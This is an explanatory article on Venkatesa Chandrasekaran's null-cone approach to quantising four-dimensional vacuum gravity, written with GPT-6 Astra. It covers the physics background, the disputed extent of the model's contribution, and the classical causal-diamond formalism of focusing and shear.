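# The quantum gravity paper written with GPT-6 Astra: causal diamonds, Einstein's equations and black hole entropy

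## What problem does the paper try to solve?

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* is a theoretical physics paper by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford University and OpenAI, who worked on it with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It appeared online on 25 November 2026. Chandrasekaran proposes a quantum theory of gravity for four-dimensional spacetime without matter, and presents derivations of the standard formula for black hole entropy and, at low energies, of Einstein's equations.

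Physicists have looked for a theory of quantum gravity for more than fifty years. General relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, covers gravity, space and time, while quantum mechanics covers matter and the other forces. Each works extremely well where people have tested it, and physicists rarely need both at once. According to *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (Crowther, 2025), they would need both to describe the cores of black holes and the first instants of the universe, at densities of perhaps 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre. Nobody can do experiments under those conditions. The quantum effects of gravity should become strong near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, whereas the Large Hadron Collider reaches roughly 10⁴ GeV (Benetti Genolini, 2025, *Introduction to black hole thermodynamics*). For now, physicists must therefore judge a candidate theory by whether it is consistent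 and whether it reproduces what they already believe about gravity.

### Gravity as geometry

In Newton's physics, space and time are a fixed stage on which things happen. In general relativity the stage itself changes. Its basic variable is the metric, g_μν, a set of ten numbers at every point of spacetime from which one can compute lengths, durations and angles. Einstein's equations tie the metric to matter:

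R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

On the left, R_μν and R measure curvature, and Λ is the cosmological constant, a uniform curvature that spacetime has even when empty. On the right, T_μν stands for the energy and momentum of matter, and G is Newton's constant, which sets the strength of gravity. Matter curves spacetime, and the curvature determines how matter moves, so a falling stone follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime.

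"Vacuum" general relativity is the case T_μν = 0 everywhere. If Λ is also zero, the equations reduce to R_μν = 0, which fixes only ten of the twenty independent components of curvature. The other ten can be nonzero even without matter, as they are in gravitational waves, which have two polarisations, and in black holes. The Schwarzschild solution, the simplest black hole, has no matter outside its central singularity. A theory of pure gravity cannot describe a collapsing star or an atom, but people try it first because it contains most of what makes gravity difficult to combine with quantum mechanics.

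### What it means to quantise a theory

Take a single particle on a line. Classically it has a position q and a momentum p, both definite numbers, and a rule called the Poisson bracket, {q, p} = 1, encodes how they pair up in the equations of motion. To quantise the particle, one replaces q and p by operators whose order matters:

q̂p̂ − p̂q̂ = iħ

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The particle's state becomes a vector in a Hilbert space, the space of all its quantum states, and the operators act on that vector to give the probabilities of measured results. The dimension of the Hilbert space counts the states that a measurement could tell apart perfectly. An electron's spin has two, a set of n such spins has 2ⁿ, and a particle on a line has infinitely many.

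The recipe can turn one classical theory into several inequivalent quantum ones, because expressions that are equal classically, such as q²p² and qp²q, have different operator versions. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, a critical commentary on the paper, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) emphasizes this ambiguity. He adds that the resulting quantum theory isn't guaranteed to have the original classical theory as its limit, so this has to be shown.

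The procedure worked for electromagnetism. The field became an operator, its smallest excitations are photons, and the resulting theory agrees with experiment to many decimal places. By analogy, quantising the gravitational field should give gravitons. Whether gravity must be quantised is a separate question. Richard Feynman argued that it must, using a thought experiment in which a quantum measurement determines whether a ball one centimetre in diameter moves up or down. The ball ends in a superposition of two positions, so its gravitational field should be in a superposition too. Crowther considers this and similar arguments powerful but not compelling, and a fair number of physicists remain unpersuaded. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 17.7% of 1,675 respondents chose the view that gravity is not quantum.

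### Why gravity resists

The most direct attempt to quantise gravity uses the same method as for electromagnetism. Physicists split the metric into a fixed flat background plus small ripples, treat the ripples as a quantum field, and compute every process as a series in powers of Newton's constant G. They represent the terms as diagrams and order them by the number of closed loops. Each loop requires a sum over every momentum a graviton could carry around it, with no upper limit, and the sum is often infinite.

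The theories of the other forces also produce infinities of this kind, but physicists can absorb them into a few constants, such as the charge and mass of the electron, measure those constants once, and predict everything else. This procedure, called renormalisation, fails for gravity because of the units of Newton's constant, G. With ħ and c set to 1, G has the dimensions of an inverse energy squared. Each further loop brings one more factor of G, so the correction needed at that order must have two more powers of energy than the one before, as *Ultraviolet Behavior of N=8 Supergravity* (2010) explains. The terms added to the equations therefore keep changing form, from curvature squared to curvature cubed and so on without end. *Quantum-Corrected and Hairy Black Holes via Analogue Gravity* (2026) notes that each term has a coefficient that only experiment could supply.

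Pure gravity is finite at one loop. Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed in 1974 that the possible curvature-squared terms either vanish by the vacuum Einstein equations or combine into a quantity that integrates to zero in a four-dimensional spacetime of simple topology. At two loops, Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti found an infinity in the 1980s that does not vanish. It is proportional to the cube of the curvature, and Anton van de Ven confirmed it in a separate calculation.

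The infinity is a symptom of the theory's real defect, which is a loss of predictive power. *Two-Loop Renormalization of Quantum Gravity Simplified* (Bern, Chi and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that the infinity's coefficient, which contains the fraction 209/1440, changes if one adds certain fields that have no physical excitations in four dimensions. One could even choose the fields so that they cancel the coefficient. But no such choice removes the dependence of the curvature-cubed term on the energy scale, and as long as that dependence remains, the theory contains a constant that no calculation can determine.

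The defect hardly matters at ordinary energies. Each loop adds a correction of relative size (E/E_P)², where E is the energy of the process and E_P the Planck energy, so at the Large Hadron Collider the corrections are around one part in 10³⁰. *Decoherence and entropy production due to quantum fluctuations of spacetime* (2026) points out that the series is a perfectly good theory below some cutoff energy, and that its infinities do not show quantum mechanics and general relativity to be inconsistent with each other. The unknown constants all matter at once only near the Planck energy, where the series predicts nothing.

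It is also possible that the trouble lies in the series and not in gravity. A toy integral shows how this can happen:

∫₀^∞ dx / [(1 + x)(1 + Gx)] = ln(1/G) / (1 − G)

For any positive G the answer is finite. But if we expand the integrand in powers of G before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/(1 + x), which is infinite, and the later terms diverge even faster. The expansion fails because the right-hand side grows without limit as G shrinks to zero, so it has no power series there. A calculation that keeps G at its finite value throughout is called nonperturbative. The toy integral proves only that such a calculation can give a finite answer when every term of the expansion is infinite. Researchers in several programmes hope that gravity behaves the same way. One of these programmes is asymptotic safety, in which the strengths of the interactions settle to fixed values at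 very high energy. Chandrasekaran's proposal relies on the same hope but uses a different method.

A nonperturbative treatment faces different problems, which come from the structure of Einstein's equations. Four of the ten equations, called the constraints, restrict what the geometry can be at a single moment rather than determining how it changes, much as Gauss's law restricts the electric field around a given charge. The constraints are tied to diffeomorphism invariance, the symmetry by which physical results do not depend on how one labels the points of spacetime. Because of this symmetry, most of the ten numbers in the metric are redundant. To remove the redundancy, one can quantise all the variables and then keep only the states that satisfy the constraints, or one can solve the constraints classically and quantise the remaining free variables, which make up the reduced phase space.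 Chandrasekaran does the latter. The two procedures need not give the same quantum theory.

One of the constraints has a peculiar consequence. In ordinary quantum mechanics the Hamiltonian, the operator for total energy, drives change in time through the Schrödinger equation, iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = ĤΨ. In quantum gravity the constraint reads

ĤΨ = 0

and so, on the face of it, nothing ever happens. Physicists call this the problem of time. The usual equation presupposes a clock outside the system, and spacetime has no outside. Crowther cites an argument by the philosopher Karim Thébault that the difficulty shows up even before quantisation, in any classical theory whose equations do not care how one labels time. A way out is to pick some physical quantity inside the system to serve as the clock and describe how everything else changes relative to it. Much then depends on the choice of clock, and on whether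 it keeps running in a strongly fluctuating geometry.

Position raises the same difficulty. Coordinates are only labels, so "the curvature at point x" is not a physical quantity. The location has to be specified physically, for example as the place where two particular light rays cross. Ordinary quantum field theory also has a rule that measurements at two events do not disturb each other if no signal could pass between them. The metric determines which pairs of events those are, so once it fluctuates, there is no fixed set of pairs to which the rule applies. In practice, requiring a theory to be background independent means that it cannot rely on a spacetime fixed in advance to define positions or apply this rule.

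### Null cones and causal diamonds

We can use light to mark out a region of spacetime without coordinates. The light rays that leave an event form its future null cone, often called a light cone, and the rays that arrive at it form its past null cone. The surface looks like a cone when one dimension of space is left out of the drawing. The causal diamond between an event and a later one contains every point that a signal from the first event can reach and from which a signal can still reach the second.

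A flat example makes this concrete. Let the two events be ticks of a clock at rest, two seconds apart. Measure time t from the midpoint and let r be the distance from the clock. Light from the first tick spreads outwards for one second, and anything it meets after that is too far away to answer before the second tick. The diamond is therefore the region

r ≤ c (1 second − |t|)

At t = 0 the diamond is a ball with a radius of 300,000 kilometres. The surface of the ball, where the future null cone of the first tick meets the past null cone of the second, is the diamond's corner. The corner's area will matter more than the ball's volume. Banks (2025), in *Hilbert Bundles and Holographic Space-time*, interprets the diamond as holding the largest system that a detector could probe in the time it has. The same definition applies in curved spacetime, but the shape is less regular, and in a quantum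 theory of gravity the shape itself is uncertain.

The natural unit of area in this subject is the square of the Planck length, ℓ_P = (Għ/c³)^½, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres and is the only length that can be built from G, ħ and c. Near this scale, the quantum fluctuations of geometry should be as large as the geometry itself.

### The entropy of a black hole

The entropy S of a system measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can see from outside. If there are N equally likely arrangements, S = ln N, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not decrease.

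In the early 1970s black holes seemed to break that law. Witten (2024) retells the story in *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics*. John Wheeler asked his student Jacob Bekenstein what happens to the entropy of a cup of tea thrown into a black hole, and that question led to this one. A classical black hole that has settled down has no features beyond its mass, spin and charge, so the tea's entropy appears to vanish. Bekenstein wanted to make up the difference by giving the hole its own entropy, so he needed a property of black holes that never decreases. Mass doesn't qualify because a spinning hole can lose mass as it slows. But Stephen Hawking had just proved that, in classical general relativity, the area of a black hole's horizon never shrinks. Bekenstein proposed that the entropy is proportional to this area. Entropy is a pure number, so one must divide the horizon area by another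 area, and the Planck length squared is the obvious candidate.

The proposal had a hole in it, as it were. Suppose the black hole, of mass M, swallows a small energy E of thermal radiation at temperature T. Witten works out the change in total entropy, in units with ħ = c = 1 and with the modern value for the hole's entropy, as

ΔS = (8πGM − 4/(3T)) E

This is positive for hot radiation, but negative for radiation so cold that its wavelengths are much longer than the hole is wide, and then the second law fails again. Bekenstein could not fix this while assuming that nothing comes out of a black hole, because an object that emits nothing has a temperature of zero, which is inconsistent with a finite entropy.

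Hawking, who was reportedly sceptical of the idea, ended up supplying the missing piece. In 1974 he studied a quantum field around a collapsing star and found that the resulting black hole radiates like a warm body, at a temperature T = ħ/(8πGM) if the hole has neither spin nor charge. In particular it gives off strongly the same long-wavelength radiation that had caused the trouble. The temperature also settles the constant of proportionality. *Black Holes Thermodynamics and Generalised Non-Extensive Entropy* (2025) has the short derivation. Treat the mass as the energy and use the ordinary thermodynamic relation dE = T dS:

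dS = dM/T = (8πGM/ħ) dM, and so S = 4πGM²/ħ

if a hole of zero mass has zero entropy. The horizon has radius 2GM and hence area A = 16πG²M². Substituting gives the Bekenstein-Hawking formula,

S = A/(4Għ)

For scale, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has a radius of 2GM/c², or about 3 kilometres, and a horizon area of about 110 square kilometres. The Planck length squared is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres, and dividing the horizon area by four times this gives S ≈ 10⁷⁷. *Hawking for everyone* (2024) gives the same entropy in laboratory units, as 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin. By Witten's estimate, this is about 10¹⁸ times the entropy of the actual Sun. S grows as the square of the mass, so a black hole twice as heavy has four times the entropy.

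If entropy has its usual meaning here, that black hole has about e^(10⁷⁷) distinguishable quantum states. General relativity does not identify these states, and neither does Hawking's calculation, because it treats the horizon as a smooth classical surface. This is why the entropy formula became a test for quantum theories of gravity. Physicists knew the laws of thermodynamics for gases before they could explain them by counting molecular arrangements, and a quantum theory of gravity should provide the same kind of explanation for black holes. Crowther describes recovering the entropy formula by counting states as one of the two main criteria by which physicists accept or reject a candidate theory. The other is recovering general relativity, which Steven Carlip has called the "zeroth test".

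This test is unusual because nobody has observed any of this. A solar-mass black hole has a temperature of around 10⁻⁷ kelvin, far below that of the cosmic microwave background, so its radiation is too faint to detect. Confidence in the formula comes from the many different calculations that lead to it. Crowther reports that the philosopher David Wallace finds their agreement overwhelming, while Erik Curiel, another philosopher of physics, worries that proofs of the associated second law rely on assumptions that contradict one another.

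Deriving the formula is also only limited evidence for a theory of the Planck scale, because the formula already follows from the low-energy quantum theory of gravity, whose series breaks down at that scale. Any theory that behaves correctly at low energies should therefore reproduce it, whatever the theory predicts at the Planck scale. A theory that gets the formula wrong is in serious trouble, but getting it right meets only a minimum requirement unless the theory also lists and counts the states. Chandrasekaran derives the formula from a sum over the states inside a causal diamond, and how much this derivation establishes depends on what went into defining the sum.

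### The existing programmes

String theory and loop quantum gravity have made the most progress on the problem. String theory began as a model of the strong nuclear force. Its particles are vibrating strings, and one of the vibrations has exactly the properties of a graviton, which suggested, as *At the Corner of Quantum and Gravity* (2026) recounts, that the theory could unify gravity with all the other forces. Particles would meet at a point, but strings split and join over a small region, which keeps the infinities under control. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used the theory to count the states of a special class of black holes and found an entropy of A/4Għ to leading order. The theory requires extra dimensions of space and many particles that no one has seen. Loop quantum gravity is not meant to unify the forces. It applies the quantisation recipe to general relativity alone,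 using variables that describe the geometry of a slice of space, without a fixed background or a series in G. It too reproduces the entropy formula for some black holes. But *Gauge/Gravity Duality* (2025) notes that its practitioners have not found a consistent way to impose the constraint ĤΨ = 0, and with it the theory's dynamics.

Neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity has won broad support in the field. In the *Big Mysteries Survey*, 18.9% of respondents supported string theory and 12.7% supported loop quantum gravity, while the most common answer was "no opinion". *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) attributes the stalemate largely to the lack of decisive experiments and describes the rival approaches as diverging.

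According to Chandrasekaran, the string series does not determine what happens when interactions are strong, even for particles scattering in flat space, and loop quantum gravity has yet to solve its constraint in a way that recovers Einstein's equations. AdS/CFT is the one setting with a complete definition. In it, an ordinary quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of a spacetime encodes everything inside. But it requires a negative cosmological constant and a boundary infinitely far away, and the universe appears to have neither. Chandrasekaran wants a theory of a finite region in four dimensions, built from gravitational data on the region's own boundary, with G finite throughout. Physicists have already managed this for causal diamonds in three-dimensional spacetime, where gravitational waves do not exist, but in four dimensions these waves exist and cross the boundary.

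## What did GPT-6 Astra contribute?

Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, with helping to develop several of the paper's calculations and proofs. He does not say which ones. The other evidence about the model's part is indirect and comes from his earlier papers, which show how much of the approach he already had, and from similar projects whose authors explained more.

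### The author and his earlier work

The paper is 83 pages long, including appendices, and has 34 figures. Its title page is dated 23 November 2026, two days before it appeared on arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before peer review. Chandrasekaran is the only author, and the title page lists only one affiliation for him, Stanford's Leinweber Institute for Theoretical Physics. According to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), he also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, and he thanks "my OpenAI colleagues" in the paper's acknowledgements.

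He had been working on the ingredients of the theory for years. In 2022 he wrote two papers with Geoff Penington and Edward Witten, one of them also with Roberto Longo, about algebras of observables in gravity. Such an algebra consists of the quantities that an observer with access to only part of spacetime can measure, and the rules for combining them. One paper dealt with black holes and the other with de Sitter space, an empty universe with a positive cosmological constant. In 2023 he and Éanna Flanagan studied the classical variables that describe a horizon, and their January 2026 paper dealt with the algebras of limited regions of spacetime.

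The new paper draws on both pieces of work with Flanagan. Chandrasekaran cites the first when identifying which gravitational variables on a null surface are independent, and the second when describing the metric relative to a boundary that can move. He also builds on the Poisson brackets for gravitational data on null surfaces that Michael Reisenberger published in 2008. The choice of problem and much of the classical groundwork therefore predate Astra's release. This history doesn't establish who worked out the newer steps, such as the quantum theory and the argument that a causal diamond has finitely many states.

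### The acknowledgement

The paper credits the model in one sentence on page 54, as iMagazine's *Nie, fizycy nie ogłosili właśnie teorii wszystkiego* (2026) pointed out. The credit appears between the main text and the first appendix. There Chandrasekaran says that he and the model "developed" several of the paper's calculations and proofs in a "detailed, back and forth collaboration". He adds that this took many months and about 400 million tokens, and he thanks OpenAI for the computing.

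Some press coverage went further. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026), attributed the core derivations and proofs of the whole study to Chandrasekaran and Astra working together. Chandrasekaran himself mentions only "several" calculations and proofs, and does not call them the core. He doesn't say whether the model also helped with the ideas or the writing. "Developed" could mean anything from tidying up an integral to finding the key step in a proof.

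Faisal notes that the paper does not specify which steps GPT-6 Astra produced, so readers cannot tell how important its contribution was. The paper contains a closed formula for a pair of gravitons appearing and disappearing on a null cone, a proof that a causal diamond's Hilbert space has finite dimension, a calculation of the first quantum correction to black hole entropy, and an appendix relating its axioms to an older set. Finding the finiteness proof would be a central contribution to the theory, whereas expanding some integrals is work that a good graduate student or a computer algebra program might have done. The missing attribution hardly matters for judging whether the physics is correct, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

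Chandrasekaran did not include his prompts to the model, transcripts of its replies, or a record of who had each idea. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published a longer account since. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared the paper and, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was grateful that the company had such talented people working on such important problems. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote of progress towards a deeper understanding of the universe. Neither executive described how Chandrasekaran and Astra had divided the work.

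The phrase "many months" suggests that Chandrasekaran, as an OpenAI employee, most likely started on a version of GPT-6 Astra that the public did not yet have. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) dates the model's release to 3 September, less than twelve weeks before the date on the paper's title page. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days. But it already had an internal version by early August, when it credited that version with ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in a blog post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* covered. Chandrasekaran gives no starting date, and he may be using the name loosely to include earlier models.

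He also thanks fifteen physicists for discussions and comments on the draft, among them Juan Maldacena, Andrew Strominger and Penington. This does not mean they endorse the paper, and Penington has since publicly questioned it.

### What 400 million tokens amounts to

A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, such as a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a formula. In ordinary English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so 400 million tokens would be about 300 million words, as much as 3,000 long novels. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would take about ten years.

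The paper's text, including the code for its equations, is about 325,000 characters. That is roughly 80,000 tokens by the same rule, and probably more, because formulas use more tokens than prose of the same length. So the project used something like 5,000 tokens for each token in the finished paper.

Most of the 400 million tokens were probably not new text for anyone to read. A total like this normally counts the model's input as well as its output, and in a long conversation the model processes the earlier material again at every turn. If Chandrasekaran gave Astra a draft of 80,000 tokens and asked a thousand questions about it, the draft alone would account for 80 million tokens of input. Models of this type also generate long working before they answer, much of which leads nowhere. The total is good evidence of a long and intensive collaboration, but Chandrasekaran does not break it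 down, so it is very weak evidence of how much of the physics came from the model.

Better evidence that Astra could have made a serious contribution comes from a test devised by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and a colleague. They asked other physicists for research problems they had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. As Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts, the best models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results Raju presented in September, and Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. A model that good would probably be useful for the calculations in Chandrasekaran's paper. But Raju could check the model's work against known answers, which don't exist for a new quantum theory of gravity.

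### Other physics done with AI

The model's part is much easier to identify in a February 2026 paper on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The paper concerns a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to compute how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Many had expected this type of interaction not to occur. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the earlier model GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for the amplitude, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the human authors verified it.

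Blockchain.News' *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery* mentions two standard ways to check the formula. The Berends-Giele recursion builds the amplitude for many gluons from the results for fewer, which gives a separate way to calculate it. Soft theorems fix how an amplitude must behave as the energy of one particle goes to zero. A wrong formula would be very likely to fail at least one of these checks.

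The same project led to a second paper in March, on gravitons, which OpenAI describes in *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026). According to the technology publication Latent Space, the team gave ChatGPT a simple prompt asking it to repeat the gluon research for gravitons, and over about a day it produced 110 pages of calculations. It had already proved the gluon result again, using a technique the authors did not know. In the graviton project, people chose the question and supplied a worked example, while the model did a large share of the calculating.

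*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig 2026) is a closer comparison, because Nathaniel Craig also used Astra and also wanted a nonperturbative definition of a theory, meaning one that doesn't rely on a series expansion. The theory is the Standard Model, which covers the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists can define the strong force this way by replacing spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice. This is harder for the weak force because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and the most natural way of putting a left-handed particle on the grid creates an unwanted right-handed partner.

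A method from the 1990s removes the partner but leaves a phase, in effect an angle, undetermined in the rule for summing over the particles' configurations. Physicists must then choose that angle consistently for every arrangement of the force fields. Martin Lüscher had shown how to do this for a simpler class of forces, whose standard example is electromagnetism. Craig's paper extends the result to a class that includes the full Standard Model.

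Craig is far more specific about the division of labour. He proposed the strategy, then revised it several times with Astra and outside experts. He calls the final proof "Astra-led". He wrote some sections of the paper himself and extensively rewrote the model's text for others. He describes the collaboration at greater length in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post of 15 November. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports from the post that he had a strategy but had been unable to prove that it worked in every case it needed to cover.

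Craig explains that he and his colleagues proposed tests of the result, which Astra carried out. The tests included verification in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Lean's checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the steps, so Astra could use it to test its own proof without circularity. Craig also describes a second construction, which starts from a simple reference state and proceeds in roughly the opposite order. It gives the same answer, apart from the differences expected between equivalent versions. Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, the two outside experts he thanks most warmly, questioned him throughout the project.

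Chandrasekaran compares some of his results with other people's earlier calculations, but he doesn't say how he checked the steps he worked on with Astra. Oppenheim says that physics has nothing like Lean. That is true for checking whether a theory describes nature, but Craig's project suggests that a computer can check at least some of the mathematics in a physics paper.

OpenAI documented Astra's work more thoroughly for the ten math results from August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company released a 249-page paper, the Lean files and reconstructions written by the model. It also estimated that the tokens in the successful solutions cost roughly $2,000.

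### OpenAI's interest in the credit

Chandrasekaran works for OpenAI, which makes the model and paid for the computing. In the acknowledgements he thanks Altman and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, for their encouragement, and Altman then helped to publicise the result. OpenAI sells access to Astra, so it benefits when people believe that the model helped to produce a theory of quantum gravity. These ties are a reason to ask for more evidence before crediting Astra with anything beyond what the paper's one-sentence acknowledgement of it covers, though they don't make that acknowledgement false.

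A sole author also has a reason to understate the model's role, since he can't claim sole credit for whatever it did. Chandrasekaran credited Astra with "several of the calculations and proofs", a modest description for someone trying to exaggerate its role. He also volunteered the number of tokens and the source of the computing.

The other projects have similar ties to OpenAI. Two of the five people who wrote the gluon paper, Alex Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, work there, and Weil signed on the company's behalf. Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, and his paper lists the company on its title page, next to his posts in Santa Barbara. In Chandrasekaran's paper, the connection first appears on page 54.

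## How does the paper describe spacetime with causal diamonds?

Before quantising anything, Chandrasekaran rewrites ordinary general relativity in terms of quantities on the boundary of a causal diamond. Planck's constant does not appear in this half of the theory, and much of the mathematics comes from classical work by others since the 1960s. He works on surfaces of light rays because the constraints are much easier to solve there than on a slice of space.

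### Starting from light rays

Predicting how a gravitational field will develop requires initial data, normally the geometry of space at one moment and its rate of change. These data must satisfy constraints that connect the geometry at each point with the geometry at neighbouring points in every direction, so one must solve coupled partial differential equations before the prediction can start. Reisenberger (2018), in *The Poisson brackets of free null initial data for vacuum general relativity*, estimates that most of the effort to quantise general relativity directly goes into dealing with the constraints.

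In the 1960s Sachs, Dautcourt and Penrose found that starting surfaces made of light rays avoid this difficulty. On such a surface, the constraints become ordinary differential equations, as *The symplectic 2-form and Poisson bracket of null canonical gravity* explains. These equations need starting values only at one end of each ray and can then be solved step by step to the other end.

A thin bundle of neighbouring light rays has a cross-section with a size and a shape. Two numbers describe the shape, how elongated it is and in which direction, and they correspond to the two polarisations of gravitational waves. One can choose these numbers freely everywhere on the surface. The shear is the rate at which the shape changes along a ray, and it determines how the area of the cross-section grows. Shear and area together determine, in order, how the cross-sections twist along the ray, how fast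 a second flash of light leaving the surface sideways would spread, and the shear of that second flash. Each equation uses only the results of earlier ones and starting values from the edge of the surface.

Oppenheim rejects the paper's main conclusions, but the classical part looks sound to him because these equations can be integrated exactly on null cones. He cautions that they can be solved in more than one way, and he expects the quantum theory to depend on the choice.

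Reisenberger (2007), in *The Poisson bracket on free null initial data for gravity*, gives two reasons why nobody built a quantum theory on light rays decades ago, even though the constraints are so easy to solve there. First, nobody knew the Poisson brackets of the free data, and the quantisation procedure cannot start without them. Second, light rays tend to cross, after which the surface enters its own future and the data on it are no longer free. Reisenberger then calculated the brackets.

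These brackets differ from those on a slice of space, where a field and its rate of change in time are independent, like the position and momentum of a particle. On a light ray, the momentum that pairs with the shape is the shear, as Hopfmüller and Freidel confirm in *Gravity Degrees of Freedom on a Null Surface*. But the shear is just the shape's rate of change along the ray. The shapes at two points on the same ray therefore have a nonzero bracket, and they won't commute after quantisation. Shapes on different rays have a bracket of zero because nothing can travel from one ray to another while staying on the surface. Ciambelli, Freidel and Leigh (2024), in *Quantum Null Geometry and Gravity*, call this property ultralocality and use it to treat each ray as a separate one-dimensional system.

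### Two cones, two caps and a corner

A causal diamond has a sharp tip at each of its two events. Chandrasekaran cuts off both tips with caps, which are small pieces of ordinary space. Light rays spread out from the edge of the past cap along the incoming null cone until they reach the corner, S. The outgoing cone then narrows from the corner to the edge of the future cap. He places the edge of each cap where the cross-sectional area of every thin bundle of light rays is ε² times its area at the corner, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In the flat diamond with a radius of 300,000 kilometres and ε = 0.01, each cap would be a ball with a radius of 3,000 kilometres.

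Data on the past cap and the incoming cone determine the geometry inside the diamond and on the outgoing cone. The past and future caps then serve as the start and end of a process, so in the quantum theory one can ask how likely a given state on the past cap is to become a given state on the future cap.

Chandrasekaran argues that cutting off the tips doesn't discard whatever happens there at the Planck scale, because a second diamond can always cover the part that the cap removes from the first.

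The drawback of the caps is that they are spacelike, so the ordinary constraints apply on them and do not reduce to equations along rays. He doesn't solve these constraints, but defines the allowed data as those that come from actual solutions of Einstein's equations, for which the constraints hold automatically. This is legitimate in the classical theory, but it means that only the data on the cones are free in the useful sense that Sachs and the others discovered.

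### Gravity with two fields instead of one

Chandrasekaran uses first-order gravity, which replaces the metric with two fields, the tetrad and the spin connection. These are more convenient than the metric for describing a boundary made of light rays.

A tetrad is a set of four perpendicular unit vectors at every point, one along time and three along space, like a clock and three rulers in a tiny laboratory. Of the sixteen numbers needed to specify it, ten contain the same information as the metric, and the other six record the laboratory's orientation and velocity, which are matters of choice. The spin connection describes how the laboratory must turn or change velocity to stay aligned when carried to a neighbouring point. In Einstein's original version, the connection follows from the metric by definition. Here it is an independent field, and the equations of motion force it to take the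 usual value.

The theory follows from an action, a single quantity whose stationary points are the solutions of the equations of motion:

I = (1/16πG) ∫ (B_μν ∧ F^μν − ½ Φ_μνρσ B^μν ∧ B^ρσ) + boundary terms

F is the curvature of the spin connection, and B is a field that assigns oriented areas to small patches of surface. The first term alone gives what physicists call BF theory, which has no gravitational waves and whose solutions all look alike locally. The second term contains Φ, a multiplier that enforces the simplicity constraint, which requires B to come from a tetrad. B has 36 components at each point, and the constraint removes 20, leaving the 16 of the tetrad. The constraint has more than one type of solution, and Chandrasekaran selects the type that gives general relativity, including gravitational waves. This way of writing Einstein's theory is not speculative, and Jerzy Plebański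 published it in 1977.

The formulation has two advantages for the diamond. First, the simplicity constraint contains no derivatives, so it adds no term at the boundary, and the variables that join regions in BF theory also work for gravity. Second, the spin connection explicitly includes boosts, which the corner's area controls.

### The focusing equation

For each ray, let ϱ be the square root of the cross-sectional area per unit solid angle. On a sphere, ϱ is just the radius. Proper time doesn't pass along a light ray, so one measures progress along it with an affine parameter, u, which in flat spacetime is proportional to distance. The focusing equation, which relativists call the Raychaudhuri equation, then says that in a vacuum

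d²ϱ/du² = −(ϱ/8) |dq̄/du|²

where q̄ is the matrix that describes the shape of the cross-section, and |dq̄/du|² is the squared size of its rate of change. If the shape stays the same, the right-hand side is zero and ϱ grows at a steady rate, as it does for a flash of light in empty flat space. Any change of shape makes the growth slow down. The cosmological constant does not appear in this equation, so it holds whatever value that constant has.

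It may seem strange that a mere change of shape affects the area. Suppose that parallel rays with a square cross-section meet a gravitational wave whose tidal effect has constant strength k. In a vacuum the wave squeezes one side exactly as strongly as it stretches the other, so the lengths of the two sides change by the factors

cos(√k u) and cosh(√k u)

When √k u reaches 0.5, one side is 12.2% shorter and the other is 12.8% longer. These changes nearly cancel, but the area still falls by about 1%. Reversing the wave swaps the two sides and has the same effect on the area, which is why the shear enters the focusing equation as a square. Gravitational waves therefore focus light even without matter.

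### The clock

Chandrasekaran turns this slowing into a clock. He labels positions along a ray by v, the ratio of ϱ to its value ϱ_S at the corner, so that v runs from ε at the edge of the cap to 1 at the corner. Let p be the slope dϱ/du at the cap. Integrating the focusing equation once gives the slope further out:

dϱ/du = p exp(−Ξ(v)), with Ξ(v) = ⅛ ∫ s |dq̄/ds|² ds from ε to v

Ξ is the accumulated shear. It starts at zero and can only grow. Since the slope is smaller by a factor of exp(−Ξ), each further step in v takes a longer stretch of u, and adding up the steps gives the clock reading for that ray:

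u* = p × (u at the corner − u at the cap) = ϱ_S ∫ exp(Ξ(v)) dv, from ε to 1

The factor p is there because the affine parameter has no natural unit. Doubling u everywhere on a ray halves p, so the product stays the same.

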